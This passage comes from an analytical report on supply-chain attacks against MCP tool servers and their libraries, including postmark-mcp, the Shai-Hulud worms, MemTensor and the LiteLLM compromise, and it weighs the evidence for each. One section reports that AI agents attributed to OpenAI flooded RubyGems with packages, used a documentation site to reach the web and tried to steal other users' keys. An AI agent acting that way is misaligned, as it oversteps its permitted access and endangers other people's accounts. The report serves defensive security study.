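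Both studies tracked only the registry entry, which doesn't include the tools' definitions or the list of libraries. By these measures, `diary-server` would count as stable even if new installations included a trojaned release of `header-reader`.

### Silent changes, stars and serious findings

Kraishan found that servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a serious finding compared with unchanged servers. Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without one. For example, if 10 of every 100 unchanged servers had a serious finding, their odds would be 10 to 90, and a ratio of 2.96 would mean that about 25 of every 100 changed servers had one.

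Rewriting a description does not open a server to the network, so a direct causal link seems unlikely. Kraishan suggests that both the changes and the weaknesses come from careless maintenance. Other differences between servers could also explain the link. Older servers have had more time to change and also have more findings. Larger servers give the scanner more lines to flag, rightly or wrongly. Only servers with remote addresses can move to another host, and those servers had more serious findings to begin with. The ratio does not adjust for any of these differences. Preventing silent changes would not fix the code, but such changes may still be an easy way to identify servers worth a closer look.

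Stars are a poor guide too, since their correlation with the number of findings across all scanned servers was practically zero (0.008). When Kraishan divided the servers into ten equal groups by stars, the top group had the lowest share of serious findings, 7.5%, and the second group from the bottom had the highest, 18.6%. Kraishan speculates that servers in that second group are visible enough for people to install them but not enough for anyone to review them. I doubt it, because 7,156 servers had no stars and each group held only about 1,435. Every server in the lowest groups must therefore have had zero stars, so popularity cannot explain a difference between those groups.

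Among servers of the same size and age, those with more stars are less likely to have a serious finding. In Kraishan's model, a server with 1,000 stars has about one-fifth the odds of a serious finding compared with an otherwise identical server with none. However, popular servers tend to be larger, and larger servers have more findings, so stars are much less useful to someone choosing from a list. All the visible features in the model together explain little of the variation in serious findings. TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You*, an analysis of 9,695 servers, also finds that popularity is a poor guide to security, as are recent activity and verification badges.

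### The libraries underneath

Hasan and colleagues, Li and Gao, and Kraishan all examined the servers' own code. So did *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), which used the code checker CodeQL. Kraishan's test for unpinned dependencies checks a server's list of libraries but not the libraries themselves. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) counts the libraries that servers declare, so it covers direct dependencies but not transitive ones.

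Hasan and colleagues make a misleading comparison between their 7.2% and an earlier finding that 40% of npm packages depend on code with known vulnerabilities. They observe that the checker found far fewer problems in MCP servers, but their scan did not cover dependencies.

Measuring a server's full dependency tree requires installing the server and checking every package installed with it. Bindfort did this for 31 server packages, 21 from npm and 10 from PyPI, in *The MCP package looked clean. The installed tree did not*. Looking up only the named packages produced one finding, while looking up everything installed with them produced 69, of which 2 were critical and 34 high severity. These findings were in 11 of the 31 trees. In a separate post, Bindfort says a typical installation has around 179 dependency records.

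The contrast between 1 and 69 is convincing because both checks covered the same packages. The share of affected trees, 35%, is much less certain. Even a random sample of 31 packages would leave a range of about 21% to 53%. Bindfort also doesn't name the packages or explain how it chose them, and it has an interest in selling such audits.

The software security company Anchore did the largest count that covers servers' full contents. In September 2025, it scanned 161 popular MCP servers on Docker Hub, which distributes container images. These images bundle a program with its libraries and parts of an operating system. Anchore found 9,000 known vulnerabilities, 263 of them critical. The images held more than 36,000 npm packages. One small library, `minipass`, appeared almost 700 times, so some images must have contained several copies.

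The total of 9,000 vulnerabilities is a poor measure of danger because most were in packages from the Debian operating system, and Debian's own security team had rated the vast majority of those negligible. The 263 critical vulnerabilities are more informative. Of these, 112 were in operating system packages and 149 were in Go, npm or Python packages, which a server's author chooses or inherits.

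A container image keeps the software versions it was built with, including their flaws, until someone rebuilds it, whereas a fresh installation through npx usually picks up newer releases. Anchore's counts therefore cannot represent the servers on people's laptops. The counts can also go out of date quickly. The database company ClickHouse updated its image, the worst in the sample, after Anchore contacted it and before the results came out.

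The Bindfort and Anchore tree scans found flawed code but did not test whether it was reachable or whether an attacker could trigger it. Kraishan's labels at least let a reader adjust the scanner's findings downward. No such adjustment exists for the tree scans. Estimating one would require taking a random sample of servers and tracing, for each flagged library, whether the server ever calls the faulty function.

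## Trojaned libraries and how they get in

The tree scans by Bindfort and Anchore looked for previously reported flaws. If an attacker had added malicious code to one of the scanned libraries that morning, neither scan would have detected it, and a launcher could have downloaded and run it within seconds.

### What makes a library trojaned

A trojaned library is a release to which someone has deliberately added hostile code, so `header-reader` 2.3 can be clean, 2.4 trojaned and 2.5 clean again. In a vulnerable library, the flaw is unintentional. For example, a library that sends passwords to the wrong address is vulnerable if its maintainer mistyped the address, but trojaned if somebody chose that address to collect the passwords, even though the code may look nearly the same.

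Intent also affects how quickly harm occurs, because a trojan's author decides when it runs and what it takes. A program that steals passwords and keys can finish within a minute, and they remain exposed even after a later update removes the program.

A trojaned library also differs from a hostile server, whose own publisher intends the harm, and from tool poisoning, which works only if the model follows hidden instructions. Hostile code in a library does not depend on the model to work, so a more cautious model would not protect against it.

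### Why vulnerability scanners miss it at first

Vulnerability scanners depend on published records, so they can't identify a trojan until someone has found it and published a record. The team behind crates.io, the Rust package registry, publishes an advisory whenever it removes a package for containing malware (Harvey, 2026, *crates.io*). By then, people may have been installing the package for hours or weeks.

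Records can also be incomplete at first. OSV's *Malicious code in @postman/postman-mcp-server (npm)* (2025) covers three trojaned releases of a tool server from Postman, a company that makes software for testing web services. Amazon's malware detection service reported two on the afternoon of 24 November 2025, and Google's open-source security team added the third almost eight hours later. Until then, a scanner that relied on this record would have passed the third release. The record's ID begins with MAL, for malware, so a scanner that reads only CVE IDs would have missed all three.

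Some security companies therefore look for suspicious changes in what a package does, which can catch a trojan that nobody has reported. Koi sells such a service and used it to find `postmark-mcp`, but Koi's account of one success doesn't show how many trojans the service misses or how often it raises a false alarm.

### postmark-mcp, a trojan without a trojaned library

The unofficial Postmark server that secretly copied users' email was an npm package called `postmark-mcp`. Its publisher had copied a genuine server of the same name from Postmark's GitHub repository. The first fifteen versions worked like the original. The sixteenth, 1.0.16, had one extra line that added the publisher as a blind-copy recipient.

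The server itself was hostile and the problem did not come from the libraries it used, so this was not a case of a trojaned library. Only people who installed this one package were at risk.

An agent had little chance of detecting the extra recipient, because the server added it after receiving the model's request to message a certain person, then reported success. A user who checked each tool call before approving it would have seen only the model's harmless request.

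Koi describes the publisher as a software engineer who used a real name and had a record of legitimate projects. According to The Hacker News, the publisher first uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the hostile version on 17 September. These dates do not support Koi's account that developers came to trust the package over months. Two days is too short for a package to earn much trust, so the borrowed name probably mattered more than the fifteen clean versions.

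Koi's impact figures are estimates, and the company itself calls them a "guestimate". It started with 1,500 downloads a week and assumed that 20% were in active use. It then treated those 300 copies as 300 organisations, each sending 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. The Hacker News puts the package's total downloads at 1,643, so the weekly figure accounts for most of the downloads it ever had on npm, and some of those were of clean versions. Neither download count measures how many emails the publisher received.

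After Koi got in touch, the publisher deleted the package from npm. This prevented new installations, but copies already on people's machines could keep forwarding email.

An attacker can register a lookalike name without breaking into anything, and AI coding tools have created a new version of this trick. A language model sometimes recommends a package that doesn't exist, and an attacker can register the invented name and wait for people to install it. Andrew Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, calls this slopsquatting and credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

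### How attackers get into genuine projects

Filippo Valsorda, a professional open-source maintainer, looked for the causes of 18 attacks from 2024 and 2025 that compromised genuine projects. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison, five began with phishing, about five with stolen long-lived credentials, four with faults in automated GitHub workflows, and three with maintainers who gave access to someone untrustworthy. One involved an expired domain. The survey excludes impostors such as `postmark-mcp`, so it doesn't measure how common lookalike packages are.

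The polyfill.io case of 2024 shows what can happen when a trusted project changes hands. The site supplied JavaScript that helped older browsers display modern web pages, and many websites loaded the code directly from it. Andrew Betts, who created the service, never owned the domain and could not stop its sale. The new owners appear to have used the domain to send out malicious code, which reached websites without any change by their own developers. According to Willison's headline, the attack affected more than 100,000 sites.

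An attacker can gain the same power by stealing a maintainer's account. In September 2025, attackers used one npm account to publish malicious versions of 18 packages with more than 2 billion combined weekly downloads, including `debug` and `chalk`. According to Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*, these packages are indirect dependencies of the official TypeScript SDK. A user who started a legitimate MCP server through npx while the malicious versions were available could therefore have downloaded malicious code from a library the server's developer had never chosen.

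The malicious code mainly targeted cryptocurrency wallets, and npm removed it quickly. Stacklok, which sells a product for isolating tool servers, reports that a "significant percentage" of npm-based servers were at risk but gives no number.

Attackers sometimes work hard to get one person's access. When the trojaned release of axios appeared in March 2026, Willison thought a long-lived npm token had probably leaked. The axios team later described an elaborate deception aimed at one of its maintainers. In September the Rust project warned of a similar campaign, in which attackers invite a developer to a video call about a job or contract and then ask them to install a missing audio component. Willison says the trick had worked against the maintainers of one Rust library the month before.

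Attackers also target the build, the automated process that turns a project's source code into a package and publishes it. This process often has access to publishing credentials, so an attacker who can influence it may not need a maintainer's password. The attackers who trojaned LiteLLM in March 2026 probably got its PyPI credentials through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran during its build.

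### The Shai-Hulud worms

A worm can automate the theft of publishing credentials. When a developer installs a package infected with the Shai-Hulud worm, the worm collects the credentials on the developer's machine, finds the packages that those credentials can publish, adds itself to them and releases new versions. If someone who installs one of the new versions also publishes packages, the cycle repeats.

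The first Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm in mid-September 2025, about a week after the attack on `debug` and `chalk`. The second worm, in November, infected Postman's MCP server. Versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of the server stole credentials and posted them publicly on GitHub. According to OSV, the worm could also destroy the user's home directory.

Customers who installed those versions were using the company's official server, so the usual advice to avoid unofficial servers would not have protected them. As with `postmark-mcp`, though, the hostile code was in the server package, not in a library it depended on. Other tool servers were at risk only if the worm reached their developers and published with their credentials.

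In early August 2026, a variant called ChainDrop infected hundreds of npm packages. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reports that it also reached version 0.5.144 of `tensorlake`, a library that connects programs to Tensorlake's cloud services. Any tool server that installed this trojaned version as a dependency would have brought in the worm.

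The Tensorlake case is also an example of a compromised build. According to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026), someone added hostile files to the project's main branch under a maintainer's name early on 7 October. A day later, the project's own release workflow packaged those files and published them to npm. The release came from the right repository through the right process, so checking its origin would not have exposed the problem. The worm could also generate provenance attestations (signed statements about a package's source and build) for the packages it republished.

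The worm started from an install script, so users of npm 12 should have been safe unless they had approved the script. On other machines, the worm collected passwords and keys from many places, including the MCP configuration files of Claude, Cursor, Windsurf and other hosts. Because these files often hold keys, a trojaned library in one program can expose the accounts behind many of the tool servers on the machine, even if none of those servers uses the library.

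Uninstalling `tensorlake` did not necessarily remove the worm, because the worm also wrote settings files into other projects on the machine so that it would run again when someone opened one of them in Claude Code or Visual Studio Code. The worm also kept checking whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. If the owner cancelled the token, the worm ran further code from the attacker, probably to destroy data.

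### MemTensor

Blocking install scripts would not have stopped an attack two weeks earlier on MemTensor, the developer of MemOS. MemOS lets AI agents store information and look it up later. On 23 September 2026, attackers published hostile versions of two MemTensor packages, a Python library called MemoryOS and a plugin for the AI agent OpenClaw.

The plugin ran the hostile program whenever the agent started or looked something up in its memory. 林 (2026), in *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵*, a Taiwanese news report, explains that each lookup also passed the user's current prompt to the program. Any confidential information the user had just typed was therefore exposed, along with the keys on the machine. The plugin extends an agent directly and is not a tool server, but an attacker could hide code in a tool server's libraries in the same way.

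The attackers alternated malicious and clean versions of the plugin. Versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 were malicious, and 林 suggests that the attackers were testing improvements. The attackers might already have stolen the keys of someone who updated from 0.1.21 to the clean 0.1.22, and checking only the currently installed version would miss that exposure.

Reports differ on how the attackers got in. 林 describes malicious code submitted directly from a maintainer's GitHub account, while ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) says the attackers took publishing tokens from the project's automated release process. Both could be true, since someone who controls a maintainer's account may be able to change that process.

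The program contained functions for republishing packages, and the headline of 林's report calls it a worm, but nobody had seen it spread when the report appeared three days after the attack. The hostile releases came out between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026), Socket's warning, appeared at 09:16, almost seven hours after the first hostile release.

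### The fake servers of December 2026

Some attackers avoid package registries. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) describes two servers that the security company Apiiro found on GitHub. Their stated purpose was to help users of the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster check their trading volume and reward points. Users had to copy the code from GitHub and add the server to a host such as Claude or Cursor.

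When the host started the server on a Windows machine, the server installed its dependencies and downloaded the hostile program. In Apiiro's test, this took about 18 seconds the first time and 7 seconds on a later start. The program was running before the agent called any tool, so a prompt asking the user to approve a tool call would have come too late. The attack also did not rely on hidden instructions to the model.

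These were hostile servers, like `postmark-mcp`, and scanners that examine packages from a registry would have missed them. The projects' popularity and recent activity would also have misled people who relied on them. Of the 1,319 accounts that starred, copied or commented on the projects Apiiro measured, 1,222 appeared to be fake. A bot made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes. One of the operation's projects came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might run.

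The hostile program stole data. It also replaced any cryptocurrency address the user copied to the clipboard with one belonging to the attackers, so that the next payment would go to them. The attackers' addresses had received about $49,900, but Apiiro does not present this as the victims' losses and published no count of victims. Some of the money may have had nothing to do with tool servers, because an earlier campaign had spread the same program in another way.

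### The RubyGems report

In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (September 2026), Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx attributed an attack on RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby language, to AI agents run by OpenAI. They counted more than 2,000 packages uploaded on 11 and 12 May. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days while it dealt with the uploads.

The agents seem to have been looking for a way to read web pages. RubyDoc.info, a site that builds documentation for Ruby packages, could be made to run a script contained in a package. The agents' scripts used the site to fetch public pages, such as meeting calendars, from three London councils, and the agents published the results inside new packages. This worked without anyone installing the packages. Socket, which studied the packages in May, could not tell whether they were spam, an experiment or an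 early version of a worm.

The researchers' evidence for OpenAI's involvement was circumstantial. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, but anyone could have chosen those names. Stronger evidence was that packages uploaded in June fetched 49 of the same files as a group of agents that had taken over a German wiki, an incident the researchers had already linked to OpenAI.

OpenAI then confirmed that its agents were involved. The company said the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*). RubyGems says it cannot tell from its own evidence who wrote the packages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*).

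Some packages contained code that tried to steal other users' RubyGems keys, so "benign" is a poor description of this part of the episode. The code tried to exploit a flaw that could give one user's key to another for up to an hour. With a stolen key, an agent might have been able to publish a trojaned release of someone else's library. Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the attempts succeeded. Adlam writes in *RubyGems May Attack* that RubyGems found no evidence that they had.

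There is also no evidence that the agents altered an existing package. The maintainers said in May that existing packages had not been compromised, as Kovacs reported at the time in *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*. Adlam adds that RubyGems lets no one overwrite a published release, even with a stolen key. The known facts therefore describe a flood of new junk packages and an attempt to steal credentials, which do not fit the definition of a trojaned library.

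A new release published with a stolen key is harder to rule out. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (July 2026) reports no sign of malicious use of the leaked keys but says the registry's access logs cover only a recent period. Such a release would have looked like an ordinary update from the library's owner, though neither RubyGems nor the three researchers report finding one.

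## The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two trojaned releases of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling AI models, to PyPI. About six minutes after the second upload, a tool server on a laptop at the company FutureSearch installed that release. The laptop's user, Callum McMahon, had neither asked for LiteLLM nor started the server by hand.

### What LiteLLM does

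Each AI provider has its own interface and issues its own secret keys. LiteLLM puts one interface in front of them all, so a program can switch between companies' models with little rewriting. In its first public warning, *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), FutureSearch says it uses the library to balance quality, speed and cost.

A program built on LiteLLM therefore often has access to several providers' keys. Some companies also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a shared server that forwards their requests to the models. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), such a gateway holds a broader set of credentials than a typical application.

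Besides model keys, the malware in the two releases collected cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to other machines. It then encrypted this data and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own and had been registered the day before.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

LiteLLM ran Trivy, an open-source security scanner, during its build. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, had replaced only some of its credentials after an earlier break-in. On 19 March the attackers, a group called TeamPCP, used their remaining access to publish a malicious release, Trivy 0.69.4.

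The attackers also tampered with the ready-made step that runs Trivy inside GitHub workflows. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that they redirected 76 of the step's 77 version labels to their own code, so a project that requested an old version by its label received the malware.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), blame the compromise on three features of their build: all its steps shared one environment, that environment permanently held the credentials for publishing releases, and the Trivy scanner was not pinned to a fixed version. Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that the job running Trivy could access more than 230 secrets, including the PyPI publishing password.

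The exact route of the theft is less certain than most accounts suggest. Boost Security checked logs of the scanning job from 19 to 24 March, and every run it sampled had installed Trivy 0.69.3, which was clean. It also found no sign that LiteLLM used the hijacked GitHub step, although Snyk attributes the theft to it. A developer's machine, or a run outside the sample, may have used the malicious Trivy release.

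The official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), traces the stolen publishing token to Trivy, as does CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company that later obtained files the attackers had captured. Trivy was probably the source, but nobody has publicly identified the machine that ran the malicious copy of Trivy.

With the token, the attackers could upload directly to PyPI and skip LiteLLM's normal release process. The malicious code was not in the GitHub repository, and neither release had a matching version tag there.

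### Two ways to start the same malware

Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 (all times here are UTC) and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both contained the same credential stealer, but they started it differently.

In version 1.82.7, the attackers put their code in LiteLLM's proxy, which runs the gateway. The code ran when a program imported the proxy, so a developer who used LiteLLM only to call models could install 1.82.7 and never trigger the malware. According to OSV's advisory, importing any module in the package triggered it, but FutureSearch, Snyk and Boost Security all limit the trigger to the proxy.

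Version 1.82.8 kept that code and added a `.pth` file that also ran the malware whenever Python started, even if no program imported LiteLLM.

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, a later analysis, goes further and says the malware ran during installation with pip, Python's standard installer. That is probably true only of some installations. Python reads `.pth` files as it starts, and pip is already running when the new file reaches the disk. The malware would therefore run only when the next Python process starts, which might be a helper that pip itself launches. With uvx, this happens very soon, because uvx starts the server right after installing it.

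The `.pth` file also had a bug. It launched a second Python process to do the stealing, but that process read the same file when it started and launched a third. The processes kept multiplying, in what programmers call a fork bomb, until the machine froze.

Version 1.82.7 had no `.pth` file and produced no such warning sign. FutureSearch added this version to its public notice only at 12:30, nearly two hours after the upload, when people were already investigating 1.82.8. Without the bug in the second release, the first might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

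### On McMahon's laptop

FutureSearch had mostly stopped using the tool server, `futuresearch-mcp-legacy`. Its dependencies included LiteLLM, with no pinned version. The server was still in the configuration of Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent, and Cursor started it through uvx.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces McMahon's conversation with the coding agent Claude Code during the investigation. It gives this sequence:

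- **10:58:** Cursor reconnects to its tool servers. uvx installs 77 packages for the old server, including LiteLLM 1.82.8.
- **11:07:** The malware creates a file that would let it survive a restart, but the file is still empty two minutes later.
- **11:09:** With about 11,000 processes running, McMahon forces the laptop to shut down.
- **11:40:** McMahon and Claude Code find the malicious file in uvx's store of downloaded packages.
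- **11:58:** McMahon downloads a fresh copy from PyPI inside an isolated container, confirms that it contains the same file and emails PyPI's security team.
- **12:02:** FutureSearch publishes its warning.

According to Claude Code's reading of the logs, the old server was unusable. It kept failing because a key was missing, and Cursor kept trying to reconnect. The server was still able to install and run a trojan.

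Claude Code misdiagnosed the problem several times before getting it right. It mistook the suspicious processes for its own and reported that they were not malware, but McMahon did not believe this and kept asking. After McMahon and Claude Code deleted the malicious files, McMahon reopened Cursor, which triggered the package again.

The malware had access to SSH keys, Google Cloud credentials and the database passwords in an MCP configuration file for about eleven minutes before the shutdown. The transcript does not show whether the attackers received any of them. FutureSearch describes the damage as minimal and says no user data leaked.

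### FutureSearch's count

The day after the attack, FutureSearch searched PyPI's public download logs for the 46 minutes from 10:39 to 11:25, when it believed the two releases were available. It found 14,532 downloads of version 1.82.7 and 32,464 of version 1.82.8, a total of 46,996.

FutureSearch also identified every PyPI package that lists LiteLLM as a dependency and checked which LiteLLM versions each one allowed at the time of the attack. Of the 2,337 packages, 2,054 (88%) allowed a trojaned release.

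| Version rule | Example | Packages | Share | Accepted a trojaned release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | `litellm` | 283 | 12% | Yes |
| Minimum only | `litellm>=1.80` | 1,388 | 59% | Yes |
| Range that includes 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | `litellm>=1.0,<2.0` | 383 | 16% | Yes |
| Range that stops below them | `litellm>=1.0,<1.82` | 74 | 3% | No |
| Pinned to a safe version | `litellm==1.80.0` | 209 | 9% | No |

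Most of the packages set a minimum version and no maximum. Developers usually set a minimum because they need a feature added in that version, but the rule also accepts every later release.

The 88% figure counts a package that nobody installs the same as a popular one. It also leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM indirectly, through another framework, so the total number at risk was higher. FutureSearch did not count tool servers separately, so its data can't show how many of the 2,054 packages were servers like McMahon's.

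Not all of these packages delivered the malware, because a package did so only if someone freshly installed it while the trojaned releases were available.

The number of downloads may not match the number of environments in which the malware ran, although FutureSearch treats the 23,142 pip downloads of 1.82.8 as 23,142 such environments. As with `mcp-remote`, repeated builds can inflate a download count, and copying within a company can lower it. Temporary build machines may also hold few secrets or none. Security researchers download malware to study it, as McMahon did at 11:58, and take care not to run it. For 1.82.7, the malware ran only where a program loaded the proxy.

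### Why PyPI's figures are higher

PyPI's *Incident Report* gives more than 119,000 downloads, about two and a half times FutureSearch's count, and a much longer exposure. PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload (11:58, counting from 10:39) and quarantined the package, which stops further downloads, 2 hours 32 minutes after the upload (about 13:11).

McMahon emailed PyPI at 11:58, which matches PyPI's time for the first report. McMahon had just downloaded the trojaned release from PyPI, which would have been impossible if the quarantine had begun at 11:25. FutureSearch's transcript therefore contradicts the closing time in its later analysis.

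The same evidence rules out the "about 40 minutes" in LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), a figure that Dholakia and Jaff repeat. Snyk puts the quarantine at about 13:38, much closer to PyPI's time.

The longer window is enough to explain the extra downloads. FutureSearch's count averages about 1,020 downloads a minute. PyPI's total is roughly 72,000 higher and covers another 106 minutes, which averages about 680 a minute for the added time. A slower rate is plausible because a public warning had been on LiteLLM's GitHub page since 11:48.

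The attackers tried to bury that warning. Snyk counted 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts within 102 seconds, starting at 12:44. Boost Security found that most of the comments in the thread were stock phrases such as "Thanks, that helped!" At 12:49 the attackers used the chief executive's GitHub account to close the report. By PyPI's timeline, the trojaned releases stayed available for about another 20 minutes. During that time, anyone who checked the project's page would have seen a closed report.

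A person who installed LiteLLM at 12:30 and trusted the 40-minute figure would wrongly conclude that they were safe. LiteLLM's advice to treat any installation up to 16:00 as suspect is more cautious than its estimate.

PyPI also estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version. People normally install the library 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. The trojaned releases averaged about 780 downloads a minute, which is 46% of the normal rate. The estimate depends on traffic that morning being typical of the week.

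This percentage is far lower than FutureSearch's 88% because it is a share of installations rather than packages. A company may use a package with a loose version rule and still install an older LiteLLM every time if its own lock file specifies that version.

### Who escaped

The attack did not affect users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, because the image's build pins exact versions and did not use the trojaned releases. Customers of LiteLLM's hosted service and people who installed the library from its source code on GitHub were also unaffected.

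A lock file created before the attack protected a project, whatever versions the project's rules allowed, unless someone regenerated the file while the trojaned releases were available. FutureSearch's download data fit this. Downloads of safe versions came more often through uv, a newer installer that works with lock files, while downloads of the trojaned versions came mostly through pip.

One project on McMahon's laptop used LiteLLM 1.70.4, with a rule that excluded version 1.77.3 and everything after it, and the attack did not affect that project. The trojaned release reached the laptop only through the old tool server.

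Snyk lists ten other projects under the heading "Confirmed impact", including the agent frameworks DSPy and CrewAI. Their maintainers or users filed changes or reports that day to exclude the two versions, but this does not show that the projects had installed either one.

### From LiteLLM to Telnyx

Three days later, TeamPCP trojaned `telnyx`, a telecommunications company's Python library with about 790,000 downloads a month. The malicious code in the first release, 4.87.1, did nothing because of a one-letter mistake. The attackers published a working version, 4.87.2, sixteen minutes later.

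In *TeamPCP Strikes Again*, Raj and Misal (2026) found the same public encryption key in the Telnyx and LiteLLM malware. This is strong evidence of a common author, because an impostor who copied the public key to frame TeamPCP could not have read the stolen data without the matching private key.

How the attackers got Telnyx's publishing token is less clear. Raj and Misal of the security company Endor Labs think the LiteLLM malware most likely stole it from an infected machine. PyPI and the official advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3* (2026), instead name Trivy as the source. Telnyx (2026) was still investigating when it published its notice.

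Raj and Misal point out that three days is about the time needed to sort through stolen credentials. But TeamPCP had been collecting credentials through Trivy for eight days by then, so the timing doesn't favour one explanation over the other. If the official account is right, LiteLLM and Telnyx were both compromised through Trivy, and the LiteLLM trojan did not cause the Telnyx one.

PyPI took 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine `telnyx`, longer than it took for LiteLLM, even though the quarantine was automatic once enough trusted reporters had flagged the package.

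### Later findings on the damage

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models and works with OpenAI and Anthropic, confirmed a breach a week after the attack. In a statement quoted by The Record, the company said it was one of thousands of firms affected through LiteLLM. Nolan (2026) reports that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) calls Mercor the first organisation to officially acknowledge that the campaign had harmed it. The extortion group LAPSUS$ says it took about 4 terabytes, a figure that comes only from the group.

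In August, CloudSEK published an analysis of roughly 434,000 files that the attackers had captured. It linked the files to more than 2,500 organisations, including NVIDIA, Cisco and Siemens. The Hacker News stresses that these totals do not count victims. One organisation can account for many files, and although a file may show that one automated job at a company ran the malware, it doesn't show that anyone used the stolen credentials. CloudSEK would not say whether any of the organisations disputed being included.

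Much of this exposure also predates the LiteLLM releases. SOCRadar (2026) describes the PyPI attack as the last stage of a five-day collection that began with Trivy. Two other confirmed breaches, at the security company Checkmarx and in a European Commission cloud account, also came through Trivy. The Commission lost about 92 gigabytes of compressed data. Attributing these losses to the LiteLLM attack would overstate the damage the trojaned library did.

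The final damage may take a long time to appear. In July the FBI warned that people linked to the group would probably use the stolen credentials long after the original attacks.

### The October repeat

After the March attack, LiteLLM separated the steps of its build. Like Telnyx, it also adopted PyPI's trusted publishing, which replaces permanent upload tokens with short-lived ones tied to a project's own release process. FutureSearch had argued that this would have prevented the attack.

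On 21 October 2026, attackers published another trojaned release, LiteLLM 1.107.0, this time through the project's own release pipeline. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a master key that someone had left in a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*, reports that the attackers used stolen tokens to submit and approve the malicious packages.

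*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the malware again ran at Python start-up. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) reports that the malware stole cloud credentials, developer secrets and AI providers' keys. The attackers also reached LiteLLM's Docker images, which had been safe to run in March.

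## What version pinning fixes and what it leaves open

The trojaned LiteLLM release reached Callum McMahon's laptop through a tool server that accepted any version, while a project with a stricter version rule was not affected. Security advice for MCP users therefore often starts with pinning, which means accepting exactly one version of a package. Pinning helps more when it covers more of the packages in the dependency tree. It can block a trojaned release, but it also blocks the next security fix.

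### Degrees of pinning

Suppose a user installs version 3.1.0 of the invented `diary-server` today, when the newest version of `header-reader`, one of its five libraries, is the clean 2.3. Tomorrow, an attacker publishes the trojaned 2.4. Whether the next installation includes 2.4 depends on what the user has pinned.

| What the user fixes | Example | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (an open specifier) | `diary-server` | All six packages |
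| A range of versions | `diary-server>=3.0,<4.0` | All six packages, though the server stays within 3.x |
| The exact version of the top package | `diary-server==3.1.0` | All five libraries, so `header-reader` 2.4 can get in |
| The version of every package (a lock file without hashes) | Six entries, including `header-reader==2.3` | The files that the registry supplies for version 2.3 |
| The version and hash of every package | The same six entries, each with its hashes | Nothing in the tree until someone makes a new lock file |
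| A source commit | One commit in the server's Git repository | All five libraries, unless the installer also uses a lock file |
| A container digest | The hash of one finished image | Anything the server downloads after it starts |

If a program doesn't pin a dependency's version, reviewers can learn little from the program about what will run later. Researchers at the security company SafeDep demonstrated this in January 2026 with a Python script that named a dependency but no version. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the dependency could be harmless, or not exist yet, when someone reviewed the script. The attacker would then publish a malicious version, and the next run would fetch it without any change to the script.

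A version range can be almost as loose. When a developer adds a library with npm, the default rule looks like `^1.2.0`, which accepts any version from 1.2.0 to just below 2.0.0. A rule like `~1.2.3` is tighter and accepts only later fixes to version 1.2. Stacklok warns that even the tighter rule would have let in the September 2025 attack on `debug` and `chalk`, because the attackers numbered their releases as small fixes.

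Pinning an exact version in the host's configuration, as many guides recommend, fixes the version of the server's own package, but the libraries it depends on can still change. Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* gives the example `npx -y package@1.4.2` and says a pinned version "cannot be silently swapped underneath", which is a fair description of the package itself. For dependencies, Astral explains that uv, the program behind uvx, tries to pick the latest compatible version of each by default.

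The server's author could go further and pin the direct dependencies. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated this for 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub projects. The study rebuilt each project's dependency tree at five dates over a year, once with its real version rules and once with every direct dependency pinned, and counted the rules in each tree that would let in a new release automatically. Pinning lowered the median count only from 65 to 60, because most of those rules belong to libraries further down the tree.

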